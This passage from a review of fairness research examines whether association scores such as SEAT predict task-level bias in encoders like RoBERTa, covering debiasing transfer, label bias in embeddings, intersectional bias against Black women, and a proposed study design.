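Intervention gives stronger evidence than correlation, because if associations in the encoder cause task bias, removing them should reduce that bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa with two tasks: predicting occupations from the online biographies described earlier and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labelled examples) for each task.

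Sent-Debias finds the directions in which vectors for otherwise identical "he" and "she" texts differ and subtracts them. Applying it before fine-tuning reduced the model's association between pronouns and occupations, as intended, but barely changed the fine-tuned classifier. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier, which only counts words and has no pretrained encoder, had nearly the same ratio.

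Steed and colleagues also replaced RoBERTa's weights with random ones, which erased everything it had learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the gaps for the 28 occupations still had a 0.93 correlation with those from the normally pretrained model. The correlation was 0.64 for toxic comments, so pretraining mattered more there. Randomising the weights modestly reduced the typical bias against identity terms such as "gay" and "Jewish", but not the largest biases.

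Within the unaltered model, the occupations that RoBERTa associated most with one gender tended to have larger gaps in the classifier (*r* = 0.43), and the identity terms it associated with negative words tended to produce more false alarms (*r* = 0.59). An association score may therefore help a developer decide which groups to check first, even if it is a poor way to choose between models.

Steed and colleagues attribute most of the link between association scores and bias in tasks to stereotypes that occur in both the pretraining text and the task data. In a regression on the biographies, a 10 per cent rise in women's share of an occupation went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A change in the encoder's associations as large as debiasing produced for nurses went with only a 0.5 per cent change in that ratio. But equalising the numbers of men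 and women in each occupation did not fix the classifier's bias either. Women's share only roughly indicates what the model learns from the biographies, and removing some biographies does not change how the rest describe men and women.

### When debiasing does carry over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had better results with a different method in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while controlling its bias, for example by penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim" or preventing its vectors from revealing a tweet's dialect. They then fine-tuned it on a second dataset without bias control.

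In the table, lower numbers are better. The hate-speech rows add up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate on template sentences.

| Second task | No first stage | First stage, no bias control | First stage, bias control | Bias control in second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
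| Tweets in African American English wrongly flagged | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| Coreference gap by gender stereotype | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not reported |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the benefits transfer, but the hate-speech results are less impressive when compared with the second column. Most of the improvement came from the extra training on a similar task, which helped even without bias control. On Gab, bias control added only 1.8 to the improvement, less than the margin of error.

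The dialect result is more convincing and is the closest of the four to a test of race. Extra training alone made almost no difference, while bias control lowered the share of wrongly flagged tweets by about two percentage points. In coreference, the first stage increased the bias, and bias control only partly reversed the increase.

The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different interventions. Steed and colleagues removed gender from vectors before the model had seen any task, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the model not to rely on certain cues while it was learning a similar task. Their model carried over a way of doing the task rather than a low association score. Keeping the encoder fixed during the second stage, which might be expected to preserve the benefit, raised the share of wrongly flagged tweets from 18.8 to 35.2 per cent.

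### What SEAT shows about debiasing

Many debiasing papers measure success by association scores alone. Meade and colleagues compared several methods by their average absolute SEAT scores. One method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier to predict gender or race from the vectors, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats both steps.

| Version of BERT | Average SEAT score, gender | Average SEAT score, race |
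|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Sentence-level debiasing (Sent-Debias) | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Extra training on text with swapped group words | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Each column shows models debiased for that column's trait. The method that worked best for gender slightly raised the score for race. A developer who tested it only on gender might assume, without support from these results, that it also protected Black women.

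Meade and colleagues also found that debiased models mostly still did well on standard language tasks. This shows that debiasing did little damage, but not that it made any task fairer. The sentence-level method in the table is the same one that failed to change Steed and colleagues' occupation classifier. Given that result and SEAT's instability, a lower SEAT score is weak evidence that a system will treat people better.

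Newer methods have not closed this gap. Drechsel and Herbold use a small network to find which of a model's weights to change to alter how the model treats gender, race or religion. They tested it on models from BERT to LLaMA, but trained it on one pair of groups at a time, such as Black and White people.

### How biased labels pass through unbiased-looking vectors

A vector can reveal a person's group without containing a stereotype about it. Suppose each résumé's vector has three numbers, for pleasantness, group and skill. Every applicant has 0 for pleasantness, while White men have 1 for group and Black women have −1. An association test with pleasant and unpleasant words will find no difference between the two groups. But if past recruiters rated White men half a point above their skill and Black women half a point below, a model trained on those ratings will learn to add half the group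 number to the skill number, and removing the pleasantness number won't change its predictions.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used a commercial OpenAI embedding model to convert 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy into vectors. The applications included résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. Given the vectors for one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman, a simple classifier could tell which was which 99.6 per cent of the time.

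They next added a known bias to the admissions scores, which run from 4 to 20, by giving each man an average of *b* extra points and taking the same from each woman. They trained a model on these scores and measured its bias by changing the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application. In their setup, the model's bias in favour of men is

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias with the original scores} + 2b \times \Delta$$

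where Δ is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is a man rises when the application changes from female to male. If the vectors revealed nothing about gender, Δ would be 0 and the added bias would disappear. Isley and colleagues measured 0.91, so the model passed on nearly all of it. With *b* = 1, men's advantage grows by 1.82 points.

The model favoured women by 0.64 points when trained on the original scores, which the study treats as correct. Isley and colleagues suggest that the vectors left out some information relevant to admission that is more common among women, and that the model used gender as a substitute. A model can therefore be biased even when its training labels are fair and no stereotype is involved.

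Their study covers only gender, but the same reasoning applies to combined groups. Suppose recruiters mark Black women down by one point and nobody else, the four groups are equally large, and the vectors encode race and gender as two separate directions. The best-fitting linear model would mark Black women down by 0.75 points and Black men and White women down by 0.25 each, while marking White men up by 0.25. Part of the bias against Black women would become bias against two other groups. If the vectors also encode the combination of race and gender, the model can reproduce the recruiters' bias exactly. How closely the model can reproduce that bias depends on how well the vectors identify the group, which Lepori's gender check was meant to measure, rather than on how close the group's names are to "angry".

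Deleting names and pronouns can leave other signs of gender, so Isley and colleagues instead have a language model score each application on hundreds of expert-chosen criteria, such as coursework and work experience. They then train only on those scores. This reduced the gaps between men and women and improved the quality of the selected students.

### Missing names and noisy scores

Some tasks never use the words in the association test. A stereotype attached to "Shanice", for example, cannot affect a hate-speech filter if the name never appears in the posts it checks. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to replace the first names in one WEAT with general words for men and women because names do not occur in their coreference data. Names are also rare on Twitter, where people use handles to refer to one another.

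Random error weakens correlations too. If reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not noise, the correlation a researcher can expect to see is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{association}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{task}}}$$

When two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, even a perfect relationship between them would appear as a correlation of 0.55, which a study of 12 models could not distinguish from zero.

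Association scores are unstable, as earlier sections showed, and task scores can be noisy too. When Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues raised the setting that controls how varied GPT-2's text is, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. Estimates of the interaction between race and gender are even noisier. If their reliabilities were 0.2 for association scores and 0.3 for task scores, a perfect correlation between the two would appear as 0.24.

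Because of these problems, the low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that association scores and task bias are independent. The problems still don't justify using SEAT in place of measuring bias in the task itself, since a score too noisy to correlate with task bias can't reliably predict it.

### Debiasing for combined groups

Subramanian and colleagues' work on fairness gerrymandering suggests that reducing race and gender bias separately may leave a bias against Black women in place. Jin and colleagues trained single models to control several biases at once, including dialect and gender, but they measured each bias on a separate dataset. The results were unstable. In one version covering three kinds of bias, five of six runs failed on the coreference task.

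Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, tried to debias combined groups directly in static embeddings. They represented "Black woman" by adding the vectors for a race word and a gender word or joining them end to end. They then reduced these vectors' components along two directions, warmth and competence, which psychologists use to describe stereotypes of many groups.

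Adding the vectors rules out the effect that makes combined groups interesting. Let **u** be the direction for warmth. The interaction between race and gender along it is

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\left[(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{f})-(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{m})-(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{f})+(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{m})\right] = 0$$

where **b** and **w** are the vectors for "Black" and "White", and **f** and **m** those for "woman" and "man". Everything cancels, whatever the vectors are. Joining the vectors end to end has the same result, because each half contributes separately. The method can reduce stereotypes of Black people and of women, but it cannot find or remove one that applies only to Black women.

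Kocadag and colleagues judged debiasing by whether related words stayed close together and whether analogies still worked. These tests measure how much meaning remains after debiasing, so the study does not show whether any system would become fairer to Black women.

### Stereotypes as a harm in themselves

Association scores can be worth studying even when they don't predict bias in tasks. Many researchers distinguish harms of allocation, such as losing a job interview, from harms of representation, such as being stereotyped or demeaned. On this view, a model that links Black women to anger is harmful even if every hiring decision based on it is fair. Steed and colleagues say their results do not excuse language models or their owners for representational harms. Cabello and colleagues, who are the most sceptical about a link with fairness, still see debiasing as useful for preventing stereotyped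 text.

The representational argument is strongest when people see the model's output. If a text generator completes "The Black woman was" with "angry", or an image search for "angry woman" returns pictures of Black women, users see the stereotype directly, even though nobody has lost a job and an error rate may not reveal a problem. But people don't read a sentence encoder's vectors, so a stereotype in them reaches people only if the software using the vectors passes it on. For an encoder, the representational argument is therefore also partly a claim about tasks, but with a different measure of harm.

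It also needs evidence that the stereotype is there, which a SEAT score alone does not provide. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend WEAT for describing bias in human writing but advise against using it to measure bias in models.

### A study that would settle the intersectional case

Document search would be the most useful place to look for a link between association scores and bias in tasks, but the studies above did not test it. A search engine can compare an encoder's vectors directly, without training a classifier that might override what the encoder has learned. If association scores predict anything about the treatment of Black women, they should predict it in document search.

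Testing whether association scores predict bias in tasks would require many encoders. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Models from the same family add less information than independent ones, so a study that uses them needs more. Noise in the scores also raises these numbers. To reduce it, the study should use at least 100 names for each of the four groups, matched on frequency and number of word pieces. It should also calculate every score twice, on separate halves of the names, to estimate how reliable the scores are.

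For each encoder, the researcher would measure how close the four groups' names are to job-related praise and criticism, using whole-document vectors rather than short templates. The encoder would then rank identical résumés under different names, using the half of the names left out of the association test. The researcher would report all four group means and the interaction between race and gender for both tests. The main result would be the correlation between the two interactions, calculated separately from the correlations for race and gender. Otherwise, encoders with more racial bias in both tests could produce what looks like an intersectional link.

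The next step would be to alter the vectors so that only the interaction between race and gender changes, while the average race and gender gaps stay the same, and test whether this affects the rankings. Researchers could also train a classifier on ratings with a known penalty for Black women, as Isley and colleagues did for women in general, to measure how much of the bias comes from the labels.

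A researcher could do a smaller version now by running association tests on the models and names used in the résumé studies by Wilson and Caliskan and by Seshadri and colleagues, which together tested seven embedding models. With seven models, only a correlation above about 0.75 would be statistically significant, but Black women would at least be included in both the association tests and the résumé tests.
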